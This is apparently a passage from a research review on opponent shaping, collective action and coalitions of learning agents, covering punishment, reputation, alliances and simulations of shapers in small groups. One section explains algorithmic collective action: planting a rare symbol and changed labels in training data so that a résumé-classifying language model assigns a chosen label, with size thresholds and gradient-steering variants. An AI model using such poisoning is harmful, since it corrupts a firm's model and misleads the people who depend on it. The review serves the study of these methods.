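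Global welfare can therefore fall as the number of potential shapers rises, whether shaping is a public good or a private gain. In the volunteer's dilemma, extra potential shapers make it more likely that nobody acts, and an agent that acts earns less than those that leave the work to it. When shaping is a way to exploit others, every agent that can shape does so and earns more than the naive learners. Comparing the rewards of shapers and naive learners therefore distinguishes the two cases better than welfare alone. Souly and colleagues' shapers earned about as much as their naive co-players or far more, which suggests private gain, and welfare in their prisoner's dilemma fell once shapers were in the majority. Where several shapers must act together, adding shapers achieves nothing until there are enough of them.

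### The second-order problem

Social scientists studied the public-good case long before learning-aware agents existed. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups of self-interested people will not provide a common good without selective incentives, meaning rewards or punishments that depend on whether each person contributed. Oliver pointed out that Olson had not explained why anyone would supply the incentives. People can free-ride on those who do, which is called second-order free-riding. In a later paper (1986), the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi treated a system of sanctions as itself a public good.

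Some critics had dismissed selective incentives altogether for this reason, but Oliver disagreed, because an incentive can cost its user less than contributing costs the person it influences. She also showed that the cost of rewards rises with the number of people who cooperate, while the cost of punishments rises with the number who don't. If each costs 0.35 per recipient and nine members of a group of ten contribute, rewarding the nine costs 3.15 and punishing the tenth costs 0.35. Rewards therefore cost less when only a few cooperators are needed, as in the snowdrift game, and punishments cost less when nearly everyone has to cooperate.

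But successful punishment tends to lapse, because once enough members cooperate, nobody gains by punishing the few who don't. More members then defect, until punishing them is worthwhile again. Oliver saw such cycles in the enforcement of childhood immunisation, and learning agents may go through them too.

Members who contribute but never punish do better than those who do both. Henrich and Boyd note that punishment can spread at first if punishers privately gain more than they lose by it, but that it cannot then become more than moderately common. Dong and colleagues calculated how strongly the same pressure acts on naive learners. The gradient towards contributing and punishing is lower than that towards contributing alone, by the payoff a punisher loses per punishment times the expected number of defectors. With five defectors, the difference is 1.75 per round. If nine co-players each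 defect by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, it is only about 0.03, but it always favours not punishing.

A naive learner accounts only for the reward it loses by punishing defectors, because it treats their behavior as fixed. A shaper also accounts for the reward it will gain when they change. Learning awareness can therefore give a shaper an incentive to punish that a naive learner lacks, but that incentive is limited to the shaper's own share of the benefit.

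### Punishing those who do not punish

One proposed solution is to punish contributors who fail to punish defectors. Suppose the punishers in Dong and colleagues' game do this at the same rate as they punish defectors, giving up 0.35 to take 2 from the player they punish. For a player with nine co-players, two punishers are then enough to make punishing better than merely contributing. A player that merely contributes loses 4, while one that joins the punishers gives up 2.45 to punish the seven co-players who don't punish. Dong and colleagues found that the population moves to stable cooperation from some starting points, but only with this extra punishment.

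This strategy requires an agent to punish both defectors and contributors who do not punish defectors. An agent could punish only the defectors and keep more of its own reward. To prevent that, others would have to punish anyone who punished only defectors, and so on without end.

The temptation to leave punishment to others becomes weaker at each level. If 1 per cent of moves are defections and 1 per cent of those go unpunished, the occasion to punish a non-punisher arises only once in 10,000 moves. A small opposing force might then be enough, and Henrich and Boyd proposed a weak tendency to copy the majority. Dong and colleagues similarly encouraged agents that behave alike in the main game to behave alike when they punish, which restored and enlarged the region of stable cooperation. But the designer has to build this tendency into the agents, so the result does not explain why self-interested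 shapers would adopt it.

Members could also reward those who punish, and *Cooperation in social dilemmas* suggests that this may work better than punishing those who don't punish. Oliver described such chains in fund-raising, where organisers give business leaders lunches and publicity for getting their employees to donate. By her reasoning, though, these rewards become more expensive as more members earn them.

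### Linking contribution to reputation

Punishment would not need a volunteer if it raised the punisher's own payoff. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models a group whose members first decide whether to contribute to a public good. They then play many rounds of mutual aid. In each round, one random member needs help, and the others can give it by giving up some of their own payoff. "Shunners" contribute and help everyone in good standing, but never help a member who failed to contribute. By refusing, they keep the payoff they would have given up, and their reputation does not suffer.

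In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2, contributing lowers the contributor's payoff by 5, and mutual aid lasts 20 rounds on average. By their formula, a shunner can expect to gain about 16 from mutual aid in a group of ten and about 18 in a group of a hundred, far more than the 5 it gives up to stay eligible. The incentive does not weaken as the group grows, because each member's loss from not contributing depends on how everyone else treats it.

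The condition for stability does not depend on the size of the public good's benefit, so shunning can enforce any behaviour that hurts a member less than exclusion would, even one that harms the group. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* (2006) found in simulations that peer pressure can discourage contributing when members compete for the same rewards.

Shunning is also hard to start. In a population that practises mutual aid but ignores the public good, a few shunners refuse to help the majority, lose their good standing with it and get little help in return. The longer mutual aid lasts, the more help they miss. Panchanathan and Boyd describe several ways shunning could still spread. Within a group, chance fluctuations or individual calculation tend to favour the practice that can take over from the wider range of starting points. Competition between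 groups favours the practice with the higher average payoff. Both processes favour shunning when it is stable and the public good is worth more than the contributions that produce it.

Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that Panchanathan and Boyd's model leaves out players who contribute to the public good but refuse to help anyone, and that cooperation breaks down in a simplified version that includes them. Under the model's rules, such a player would lose its good standing the first time it refused, so the objection is strongest where reputations do not reliably record refusals.

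The model assumes that every member knows every other member's history, but keeping reliable records takes effort. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* points out that members can avoid the effort of observing and judging others by relying on other people's judgements. It proposes making members pay for the assessments in advance, which exposes those who do not pay. Learning agents on a platform that publishes everyone's moves would avoid much of this effort, but the platform's operator would then be providing the public good at its own expense.

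### Unequal stakes

A member with an unusually large stake may be willing to do the shaping alone. *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (Heckathorn, 1996) explains that Olson called a group "privileged" if the good is valuable enough to make contributing worthwhile without further incentive. If one member of the group of ten receives half the pot, it can spend 0.35 to convert a defector and gain 1.5 per round. Each of the other nine would gain only 0.17 per round, so the conversion would have to last three rounds for any of them to recover the 0.35.

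Unequal stakes also help determine who volunteers. Suppose shaping uses up 10 per cent of what one player gains from it and 50 per cent of what another gains. If both start by shaping half the time, naive learning pushes the first player to shape more and then the second to shape less, until the first does all of it. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each player must be indifferent between shaping and not shaping, so the first shapes only half the time, despite having more to gain, and the second shapes 90 per cent of the time. Learners tend to move away from that equilibrium, but agents that calculate their strategies in advance might choose it.

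When stakes are unequal, the member with the largest stake usually does the shaping and the others free-ride, which Olson (2008), in *collective action*, called the "exploitation of the great by the small". The group gets only as much shaping as suits that member, and cooperation may collapse if that member leaves, because the others have learned not to shape.

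## How large a coalition of shapers must be

If no single learner has a large enough stake to do the shaping alone, several can form a coalition and share the work. The coalition needs enough members to change what those outside it learn, and no member should be better off leaving. These requirements can call for different sizes, because each extra member adds influence but also makes the other members less necessary.

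### Alliances with a common strategy

A zero-determinant strategy lets one player tie its own payoff to its co-players' average. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, worked out what happens when k players agree to use the same one. Adding up their individual relations gives a relation of the same form for the whole alliance:

outsiders' average payoff = S × (allies' average payoff) + (1 − S) × l, where S = [s(n − 1) − (k − 1)] / (n − k).

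Here s is the slope each ally uses, and l, as before, is what each player would earn if all used the strategy. The relation holds whatever the outsiders do, even if they form their own alliance. If each ally in a group of ten uses a slope of 0.8, S is 0.8 for a lone player, 0.7 for four allies and 0.1 for eight. An extortionate alliance therefore becomes harsher as it grows, even if no member changes its strategy.

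A larger alliance can also choose from a wider range of slopes. The table gives the smallest payoff that an extortionate alliance can leave the outsiders in a ten-player public goods game, as a share of the alliance's own average payoff.

| Allies | r = 1.5 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 63% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 4 | 0% | 44% |
| 6 | 0% | 17% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% |

An alliance of k players in a group of n can prevent the outsiders from making a net gain if k/n is at least (r − 1)/r. If the allies all stop contributing, the outsiders can still contribute for each other's benefit. When each outsider gives one unit, each gets back r(n − k)/n. This is more than one unit if k/n is below the threshold, so the outsiders can gain without the alliance. The threshold rises with r, so a more productive public good requires a larger alliance.

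An alliance that reaches the same threshold has full control over the outsiders' average payoff. With r = 1.5, a lone player in a group of ten cannot fix this average. Two allies can fix it anywhere from 0.225 to 0.275, and four can fix it anywhere from 0 (the payoff when everyone defects) to 0.5 (the payoff when everyone contributes fully).

Alliances gain much less in the volunteer's dilemma. If volunteering costs 1 and the benefit is 2, five allies in a group of ten cannot hold the outsiders below 90 per cent of the allies' average payoff. Even nine allies cannot hold the one outsider below half of their average, because the outsider can always volunteer and get 1, while no ally can get more than 2.

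### Why control of the average is not enough

An alliance that controls the outsiders' average payoff may still fail to make any of them cooperate, because each outsider decides alone. If the allies in a public goods game use proportional tit-for-tat, the n − r rule for reciprocators still applies, so an outsider gains by contributing only if the alliance has more than n − r members. Extortionate and generous alliances need at least as many members.

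With r = 1.5, four allies in a group of ten can set the outsiders' average earnings, but it takes nine to give the remaining player a reason to contribute. With r = 3, it takes seven allies to set the outsiders' average earnings and eight to give them a reason to contribute. A smaller coalition needs to target its responses at individual outsiders to give them that reason.

Hilbe and colleagues also simulated alliances in groups of seven with r = 3. Extortionate alliances gained the largest advantage over outsiders, and fair ones, which used proportional tit-for-tat, reduced inequality. Generous alliances earned the highest payoffs for their members if they were large enough. Fair and extortionate allies retaliate when outsiders exploit them, which also hurts the other allies. Generous allies avoid much of this damage. But the outsiders played randomly chosen strategies and never learned,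 so the simulations don't show whether alliances could shape learners.

### Many agents steering one learner

A coalition has an easier task when it faces a single learner. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied a firm that trains a model on its users' data. A fraction α of the users form a collective and agree on how to alter their data before the firm trains the model. In the main example, the collective wants the model to give a chosen label to any item that carries a certain signal. Freelancers might insert an unusual symbol in their résumés so that the platform's software tags every résumé containing it as a web developer's. Each member adds the symbol and changes their résumé's label to the chosen one.

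Success, S(α), is the probability that the model gives the chosen label to a random item once someone adds the signal. If the model always picks the most common label for each kind of item, then

S(α) ≥ 1 − ξΔ(1 − α)/α.

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal, and Δ is the largest lead that any other label has over the chosen one in that data.

The bound comes from counting votes. The collective fails on a version of the signal only if ordinary data gives some other label a lead larger than the collective's own vote there. Ordinary data carrying the signal makes up at most (1 − α)ξ of the whole, and the lead is at most a fraction Δ of that. The collective's votes on all the versions where it fails therefore add up to at most (1 − α)ξΔ. Its total vote is α, so its failure rate is at most (1 − α)ξΔ/α.

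Rearranging the bound shows how large a collective is sure to reach a target success rate S:

α = ξΔ/(1 − S + ξΔ).

In the worst case, Δ is 1. If one ordinary item in a thousand carries the signal, a collective of 1 per cent of the population is then enough for 90 per cent success. If one in ten thousand does, 0.1 per cent is enough. The required share depends on how rare the signal is, not on the size of the population, so a larger population needs a proportionally larger collective.

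Hardt and colleagues tested this in more than 2,000 training runs of a small language model on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés. Members of the collective inserted a rare dash-like symbol into their résumés every 20 words. When they also changed their labels, they controlled the model's output with less than 0.5 per cent of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10 per cent of the résumés in the target class to make the model include that class among its predictions, and they could not reliably make it the top prediction. Collectives did worse against models with less training, as the theory predicts for a learner further from the optimum.

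Another part of the paper comes closer to opponent shaping. If the firm trains by gradient descent and the members can see the current model, they can choose new data at every step so that the next update moves the model towards their target. Their gradients have to outweigh those from everyone else's data along the way. For a simpler class of models with a single best solution, the members only have to cancel the other users' average gradient at the target. If their own average gradient there can be nine times as large, 10 per cent of the population is enough. The experiments tested planted signals, not these gradient strategies.

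These collectives can be so small because all their data goes into one model and the firm does not try to influence them in return. A coalition in a social dilemma has to change the incentives of many separate learners. If the outsiders share parameters, the coalition has only one policy to change, which makes its position closer to that of Hardt and colleagues' collective.

### Several collectives at once

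Rival collectives can make each other less effective. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two collectives, each planting its own signal for its own target class. Some pairs of collectives succeeded almost every time when each acted alone, but only about a quarter of the time when both acted. In a second experiment, on film recommendations, the size of a collective mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were.

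*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for competition to the success bound. For an ideal classifier, a collective's penalty is the combined size of the collectives with other targets, divided by its own size and multiplied by how often their altered data falls on its signal. A rival of equal size that overlaps 10 per cent of the time lowers the guaranteed success rate by 10 percentage points, and one that overlaps completely removes the guarantee.

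*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to finite samples. If M equally large collectives plant the same label on the same signal, they count as one collective with their combined size. If their signals do not overlap, each counts only for its own size, 1/M of the total. If they plant different labels on the same signal, none has any guarantee of success under ordinary conditions.

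The same paper calculates these guarantees for four collectives that together supply 40 per cent of the data. When the collectives were similar in size, their average guaranteed success rate was 97 per cent if they had the same target and close to zero if they had different targets. The paper also compares the guarantees with the performance of trained classifiers in 60 set-ups. Gradient-boosted trees met the guarantee in all 60, and logistic regression, a simpler method, met it in 58. In 17 of the 60, the guarantee was too weak to rule out any result.

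### Whether members stay

A coalition with enough influence can still break up. The standard test of stability comes from a 1983 paper on cartels by the economist Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues. A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Economists apply the same test to environmental treaties, which no third party can enforce.

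Suppose ten players play a public goods game with r = 3, so each contributor gives up 1 and each contribution gives 0.3 to everyone, including the contributor. A contribution could also represent the reward a shaper gives up to teach a defector, if the whole group benefits from the result. In a coalition of k contributors, each member gets 0.3k − 1 and each outsider gets 0.3k. The players expect a coalition to dissolve if its remaining members would lose by contributing.

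| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – | 2.7 |

Four is the smallest coalition whose members gain by contributing, and it is stable. If one member leaves, the other three would lose 0.1 each by continuing, so they stop and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.2 to 0. An outsider's payoff would fall from 1.2 to 0.5 if it joined. A coalition of five is not stable, because if one member leaves, the remaining four still gain by contributing, so the leaver saves 1 and loses only 0.3.

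The smallest workable coalition tends to be the stable one because it fails if any member leaves. In any larger coalition, a member can leave without stopping the others. With four of the ten players contributing, the total gain is only 8, compared with 20 if all ten contributed, and the six outsiders receive most of the 8.

This stability is also fragile, because a member may leave in the hope that an outsider will take its place. If one does, the member that left gets 1.2, so leaving raises its expected payoff when the chance of a replacement is above one in six. In a group of a hundred with r still at 3, the smallest workable coalition has 34 members, who gain only 0.02 each, and the chance of a replacement need only be above one in fifty for leaving to be worthwhile. A coalition of exactly the smallest size also stops working whenever one member explores or fails.

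Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, was similarly pessimistic, finding in two models that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. In the first, countries decide whether to sign, and the model determines the treaty's terms and non-signatories' behaviour at the same time. The second is an infinitely repeated game in which the countries can renegotiate, so a punishment works only if the punishers would not prefer to call it off.

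Renegotiation matters in the ten-player example too. All ten could threaten to stop contributing if anyone left, so a member who left would lose its payoff of 2. But if one left, the other nine could still get 1.7 each by continuing to contribute, so they would be tempted to drop the threat.

Two features can make larger coalitions stable, and one is a sharp threshold of influence. Suppose that shaping has no effect until six agents take part, and that each member then gives everyone 0.3, as before. A coalition of six is stable because a member who left would lose 0.8. A higher threshold can therefore help keep a coalition together.

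Dividing the group into separate coalitions can also help. In the original example, two coalitions of four would both be stable. Each member would get 1.4, and a member who left would end its own coalition and get only 1.2 from the other. The total gain would be 16, twice that of a single coalition of four. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* similarly reports that if negotiations among the twenty or so largest emitters broke down into two or three competing treaties, emissions would still fall and welfare would still rise. Competing treaties add to the same public good, whereas collectives with different targets for one classifier cancel out each other's effects.

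Whether people have reason to join a collective also depends on how much of the benefit outsiders receive. Hardt and colleagues assume that complete success has a benefit of 1, joining has a cost c, and an outsider gets a fraction f of a member's benefit. Joining is then worthwhile if the success rate S(α) is above c/(1 − f). If c is 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit, everyone has a reason to join once the success rate passes 20 per cent. Someone could pay the early members until the collective reaches that point, after which it would sustain itself. If outsiders get 95 per cent of the benefit at the same cost of joining, no success rate is high enough. Planted signals are open to free-riding because anyone who knows the symbol can add it to a résumé later without having altered any training data. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) notes that later research on algorithmic collectives has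 also identified free-riding as a problem.

### What holds a coalition of learners together

Software agents have ways of staying in a coalition that countries lack. The simplest is a common owner who trains them to maximise their combined reward. In the ten-player example, a contribution by one of k such agents takes 1 from the coalition's combined reward and adds 0.3k, so agents trained this way learn to contribute when there are at least four of them. A coalition of all ten would contribute too, since no agent is trained to gain individually by leaving. If the agents have different owners, the coalition can again break up, because each owner can retrain its own agent.

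Shared parameters also stop agents from leaving one by one, but they do not guarantee cooperation. If the common policy learns only from the effect of each agent's action on that agent's own reward, an agent that cooperates gains 0.3 and gives up 1, so all the agents learn to defect together. For them to learn to cooperate, the update has to include the effect of each action on the other members' rewards.

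Agents with separate owners could make binding commitments, for example by each running a program that contributes only if all ten agents run it. If any agent left, the others would stop contributing, so full cooperation would be stable. This works only if the owners cannot replace the programs after someone leaves, because the remaining nine would then want to keep contributing.

Side payments work best with commitment. Without commitment, payments among members cannot sustain a coalition of five or more in the example. Every member would gain 0.7 by leaving, and paying one member to stay increases what the members funding the payment would gain by leaving. But if four members are committed, they can pay each of the other six 0.7 to join and stay. The recruits then get 2.7 each, the same as they would get by leaving. The four committed members pay 1.05 each and keep 0.95, far more than the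 0.2 they had alone. This makes full cooperation possible, but each agent would rather be a recruit than one of the four who pay.

### Coalitions that exploit outsiders

In the public goods example, outsiders earn more than members, so it is hard to keep members in the coalition. When a coalition exploits outsiders, members want to stay and outsiders want to join. In the five-player illustration of shaping for private gain, any one of several shapers would lose a point by giving up shaping, and any outsider would gain a point by joining them. But each new member lowers the others' payoffs, so members have a reason to keep outsiders out, for instance by hiding their methods.

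A coalition needs fewer members to exploit outsiders than to make cooperation worthwhile for each of them. In the group of ten with r = 1.5, four allies can claim the whole gain from any cooperation, while nine are needed to give the last player a reason to contribute. A coalition's size does not determine how it will use its influence, but a small coalition of self-interested agents has less reason to be generous, because generous alliances in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations earned their members the most only when they were large enough.

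## Simulations of shapers in groups of three to five

The predictions so far come from formulas or from simulated players with fixed rules. Souly and colleagues presented the first direct test with learning agents at a 2023 workshop on multi-agent security. They placed one or more shapers in groups of three, four and five players and compared the results with those of groups containing only naive learners. The experiment is small, but no replication seems to have been published, so it is still the main evidence on meta-learned shaping in groups.

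### How the shapers trained

Souly and colleagues extended SHAPER, Khan and colleagues' two-player method, to several co-players and several shapers. A trial has 1,000 episodes, and in each one the players choose 100 times between cooperating and defecting. All the naive learners update at once after every episode, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning method that limits how far a policy can move in one step. Each trial starts with new naive learners, so a shaper has to learn to steer beginners and cannot build on what it taught an earlier group.

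Between trials, Souly and colleagues improved the shapers with evolution strategies, a method that needs no gradients. It adds random noise to a policy's parameters to make many slightly different copies, lets each copy play a trial, and moves the parameters towards those of the copies that did best. When there are several shapers, each copy is a whole group of them. The groups play separately against identical sets of naive learners, and the next generation comes from the most successful groups.

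The listed settings are a population of 100, ten sets of opponents and two parallel games, which implies about 200 million rounds of play for each generation.

For comparison, Souly and colleagues also trained groups of only naive learners and groups in which a LOLA agent replaced the shaper. This agent estimated its co-players' next updates from sampled games.

### Four games that change with group size

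The simulations covered four games at three group sizes, making 12 test cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 1 at every group size, while full cooperation gives each player 4 in a group of three, 6 in a group of four and 8 in a group of five. In snowdrift, the amount of work is fixed, so global welfare depends only on how often somebody clears the road, not on how fairly the players divide the work.

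The other two games need a larger share of the group to cooperate. In the tragedy of the commons, a cooperator gives up 3, and everyone receives 5 if enough players cooperate. A cooperator ends up with 2 if the group succeeds and −3 if it fails, while a defector gets 5 or 0. In the stag hunt, each hunter gives up 3. If enough players hunt, each hunter also adds 6 to a catch that everybody shares equally, which makes it a public goods game with r = 2.

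The table shows how the two games change with group size. "Loss from cooperating" is how much less a player earns per round by cooperating than by defecting when everyone else chooses at random, as untrained agents roughly do.

| | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tragedy of the commons** | | | |
| Cooperators needed | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that random play succeeds | 50% | 31% | 50% |
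| Loss from cooperating | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| **Stag hunt** | | | |
| Hunters needed | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Chance that random play succeeds | 50% | 69% or 31% | 50% |
| Loss from cooperating | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The four-player stag hunt has two entries because Souly and colleagues define it inconsistently. Their formula requires at least half the group to hunt, but their description requires more than half.

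They point out that the tragedy of the commons does not become steadily harder as players are added, because random play reaches the threshold more often with five players than with four. Difficulty also depends on how strongly a naive learner's first updates push it towards defection. This push is more than twice as strong with five players as with three, even though random play succeeds equally often in both games. Measured by this push, the four- and five-player games are about equally hard, and the three-player game is much easier.

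### Results with one shaper

In all the three-player games, a single SHAPER agent exploited its two co-players. With more co-players, it had the most difficulty in the stag hunt and the tragedy of the commons, and exploited them most heavily in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift. SHAPER produced higher global welfare than LOLA in most of the games.

The advantage of both methods over naive learning shrank as the group grew, but Souly and colleagues are inconsistent about how much. They write in the introduction that shaping consistently raised welfare above the baseline, but in the caption to the main chart they write that neither method found better outcomes than naive learning as the number of players increased. They also credit "model-based" methods, which include LOLA, in the abstract, but report in the main text that model-free methods such as SHAPER did better in larger groups. The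 wording in the abstract is probably a slip, since they also call LOLA model-free at one point in the main text.

The payoffs help to explain why three players were easier. Suppose a lone shaper in the tragedy of the commons never cooperates. In the three-player game, both naive learners then have to cooperate, and each does better by cooperating only if the other cooperates more than 60 per cent of the time. In the four-player game, all three learners have to cooperate, and each does better by cooperating only if the other two each cooperate more than 77 per cent of the time.

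In the five-player game, three of the four learners have to cooperate. If all four cooperate equally often, one learner's choice decides the outcome in at most 44 per cent of rounds, but cooperating is worthwhile only if that choice decides the outcome in more than 60 per cent. The learners would therefore have to settle into different roles, with three cooperating and the fourth free-riding on them.

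A shaper that always cooperates doesn't solve the problem either. In the three-player game, it gives each learner a reason to cooperate only when the other learner cooperates less than 40 per cent of the time. In the larger games, learners never have such a reason if they all cooperate at the same rate. A shaper can do more by making its moves depend on what the learners do, but it starts from a weaker position in the larger games.

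Group size matters less in the prisoner's dilemma. A shaper could adopt a strategy of cooperating only after all its co-players have cooperated. As long as the others cooperate, each co-player then gets back 1.92 points, after discounting, for every point it gives up, regardless of group size. Souly and colleagues did not analyse the strategies their shapers learned, so it is unclear whether SHAPER learned a strategy like this.

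### Exploited learners can still gain

Exploitation affects a learner differently in a group than in a pair. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues found that SHAPER averaged −0.1 per round and its naive co-player −2.8. Two naive learners averaged −2 each, so the learner did worse against the shaper than it would have against another naive learner.

In a larger group, exploited learners can still earn more than they would if everyone defected, because they benefit from each other's cooperation. In Souly and colleagues' version of the game, each player gets 1 when everyone defects. If a lone shaper always defected and every learner cooperated, each learner would get 0 in a pair but 2 in a group of three. Souly and colleagues report that shapers improved their co-players' rewards while pursuing their own.

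A more capable shaper doesn't necessarily produce higher welfare. Khan and colleagues also tested the Good Shepherd, a simpler method with a memory of at most one previous step. It averaged −1.0 and its co-player averaged −1.3, for a total of −2.3. SHAPER's better memory helped it take more from its co-player, but the pair's total was lower, at −2.9. Souly and colleagues did not test the Good Shepherd in groups, so they may have missed a method that would have raised welfare more.

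### Results with several shapers

Adding shapers had a different effect in each kind of game. In the prisoner's dilemma, global welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. It fell when most players were shapers, which Souly and colleagues attribute to excessive exploitation of the remaining naive learners.

This broadly matches the earlier five-player illustration, in which the first shaper raised welfare and each further one lowered it. But the groups in this experiment are too small to show whether the best number of shapers grows with group size. A third of three players is one, and a third of four or five is between one and two, so "about a third" is hard to tell apart from "one or two". The difference would be large in a group of thirty, where a third would be ten shapers.

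In snowdrift, more shapers meant higher welfare. The game is a form of the volunteer's dilemma, in which extra potential volunteers can make it more likely that nobody acts. The shapers avoided this by pushing the shovelling onto a naive learner. According to Souly and colleagues, more shapers made it easier to settle which learner would do it. This was unfair to that learner but did not lower global welfare, which depends only on whether the road is clear. The same method would not work in a group of only shapers, because there would be no naive learner to shovel.

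In the stag hunt and the tragedy of the commons, coordination succeeded only when two of three players were shapers. One shaper cooperated and the other defected, so the naive learner had to be the second cooperator. In the tragedy of the commons, this gives the two cooperators 2 each and the defecting shaper 5, for a total of 9, the highest the group can reach. In the stag hunt, the same roles give 1, 1 and 4, for a total of 6, whereas each player would get 3 if all of them hunted.

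Coordination failed with more players or more shapers. A shortage of shapers cannot fully explain this, because three shapers in the four-player tragedy of the commons could reach the threshold without the naive learner's help. Each would then earn 2 per round, compared with nothing if everyone defected.

### Private gain or public good

Shapers did not earn less than their naive co-players in any of the games, whereas they would tend to earn less if shaping were mainly a public good. The prisoner's dilemma is the clearest case of private gain, because the shapers took reward from the learners and having too many shapers lowered the group's total reward. Shapers also gained privately in snowdrift, but without lowering the group's total. The larger stag hunts and tragedies of the commons are harder to classify. When nearly everyone defects, all players earn about the same, so equal rewards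 may only mean that shaping had little effect.

When SHAPER could not exploit its co-players, it sometimes accepted a lower reward by cooperating, which prevented a bad outcome for everyone. This is the experiment's closest example of shaping as a public good. Souly and colleagues consider this behavior promising for populations with a few capable, self-interested agents among less capable ones.

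The experiment is a weak test of whether shapers leave the shaping to each other. None of the four games lets a player reward or punish a particular co-player, so a shaper can influence the others only through its ordinary moves. The design also does not show how far the shapers in a group had separate interests.

### Did the shapers compete with each other?

Evolution strategies optimized each group of shapers as a whole, which may have suppressed free-riding. If selection depends on the group's total reward, a change that makes one shaper free-ride on others survives only if that shaper gains more than its partners lose. The shapers would then be more like a coalition with a common owner than like independent agents.

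Souly and colleagues do not make clear how they scored the groups. They write that the next generation comes from the most successful groups, but their pseudocode does not specify whether the update uses the group's total reward or each shaper's own reward.

The results are more consistent with selecting shapers on their separate scores than on their total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper that cooperates gives up 1 and adds 2 to the reward of every other shaper, so when there are three shapers, each one that cooperates raises their combined reward by 3. Three shapers would earn 24 in total if they and two naive learners all cooperated, but only 15 if the shapers defected while the learners cooperated. Shapers selected for their total reward would therefore have little reason to exploit the learners so heavily that welfare fell.

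The four-player tragedy of the commons supports the same conclusion. At the start of training, when everyone acts roughly at random, one player's cooperation decides the outcome in three rounds out of eight. Success is worth 5 to that player, so its average benefit from cooperating is 1.9, less than the 3 it gives up. But success is worth 15 to three shapers together, so their average benefit is 5.6. Shapers with a joint score should therefore learn to cooperate from the start, while shapers with separate scores should learn to defect. The reported failure is what separate scores would produce, although a failed joint search could produce the same result.

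The shapers in each group also trained together from the beginning, so they could adapt to each other's habits over many generations, which independent agents meeting for the first time could not do. Khan and colleagues tested separately trained shapers in pairs, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which agents move around a grid and collect tokens that determine how likely they are to cooperate. Two agents that had each trained against naive learners with SHAPER averaged about 16 points per episode when they met. When a SHAPER agent met an M-FOS agent, they averaged only 7 and 5 respectively. Two naive learners that had trained together averaged about 6. Shaping skills learned against naive learners may therefore help little against an unfamiliar shaper.

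### How much weight the numbers can bear

Souly and colleagues chart normalised welfare as means and standard deviations over five runs, with no table of values or significance tests. With five runs in each condition, two averages have to differ by about one and a half standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Large differences, such as the heavy exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma, are easier to trust than the exact point at which welfare peaks.

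Five runs are especially few for threshold games, where a run tends to end in either success or failure. When Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of naive language-model agents on a two-player stag hunt, 90 per cent of runs settled on the worse equilibrium and the rest found the better one. An average over such runs mostly reflects how many succeeded. A method that succeeds 40 per cent of the time would fail in all five runs about 8 per cent of the time. The failures to coordinate in groups of four and five therefore show that success was unreliable, but they don't rule it out.

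The decline with group size also has several possible causes. The shaper's influence on each co-player may have weakened, as the theory of dilution predicts. But the thresholds and the naive baseline also changed. Naive learners are more likely to succeed by chance in the five-player tragedy of the commons than in the four-player game, which leaves a shaper less to improve. Souly and colleagues also list a single set of training settings, in which the network has a memory of only 16 units. That may be enough to track two learners but not four. Separating these causes would require changing the number of players while keeping the difficulty of the game fixed, and then repeating the test with a larger network.

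Even without those problems, we could infer little about groups of fifty from increasing the number of players from three to five. Souly and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is an especially poor guide because the value of cooperation to each co-player does not shrink as the group grows. Shaping might fail at smaller group sizes in a public goods game with a fixed multiplier, where that value does shrink.

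### Work since 2023

Later research has extended SHAPER more to new kinds of agents than to larger groups. In 2025, Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted it to language models as ShapeLLM, which replaces the recurrent network's memory with a written summary of past moves. They tested it only in two-player games. In their stag hunt, a shaper raised both players' average reward per round from 1.30 to 3.96.

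That success contrasts with SHAPER's trouble in larger stag hunts, but the games differ in payoffs as well as size. In the two-player game, a player who stays out of the hunt gets a small, safe reward of its own, and both players do best when both hunt. In Souly and colleagues' version, those who stay behind share the catch, so players have a reason to free-ride even when they expect the hunt to succeed. Testing a large stag hunt without free-riding would show whether the number of players or the temptation to free-ride causes the difficulty.

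*Intelligent Interaction at Scale* (Willi, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis by one of SHAPER's developers, adds no new experiments with groups of more than two and refers readers to those from 2023. Willi lists SHAPER's performance against other adaptive agents, including other SHAPER agents, as an open problem. He also notes that the method assumes the co-players it meets after training learn in much the same way as those it trained with. That assumption is harder to satisfy in a larger group, because a single unusual learner can change what all the others experience.

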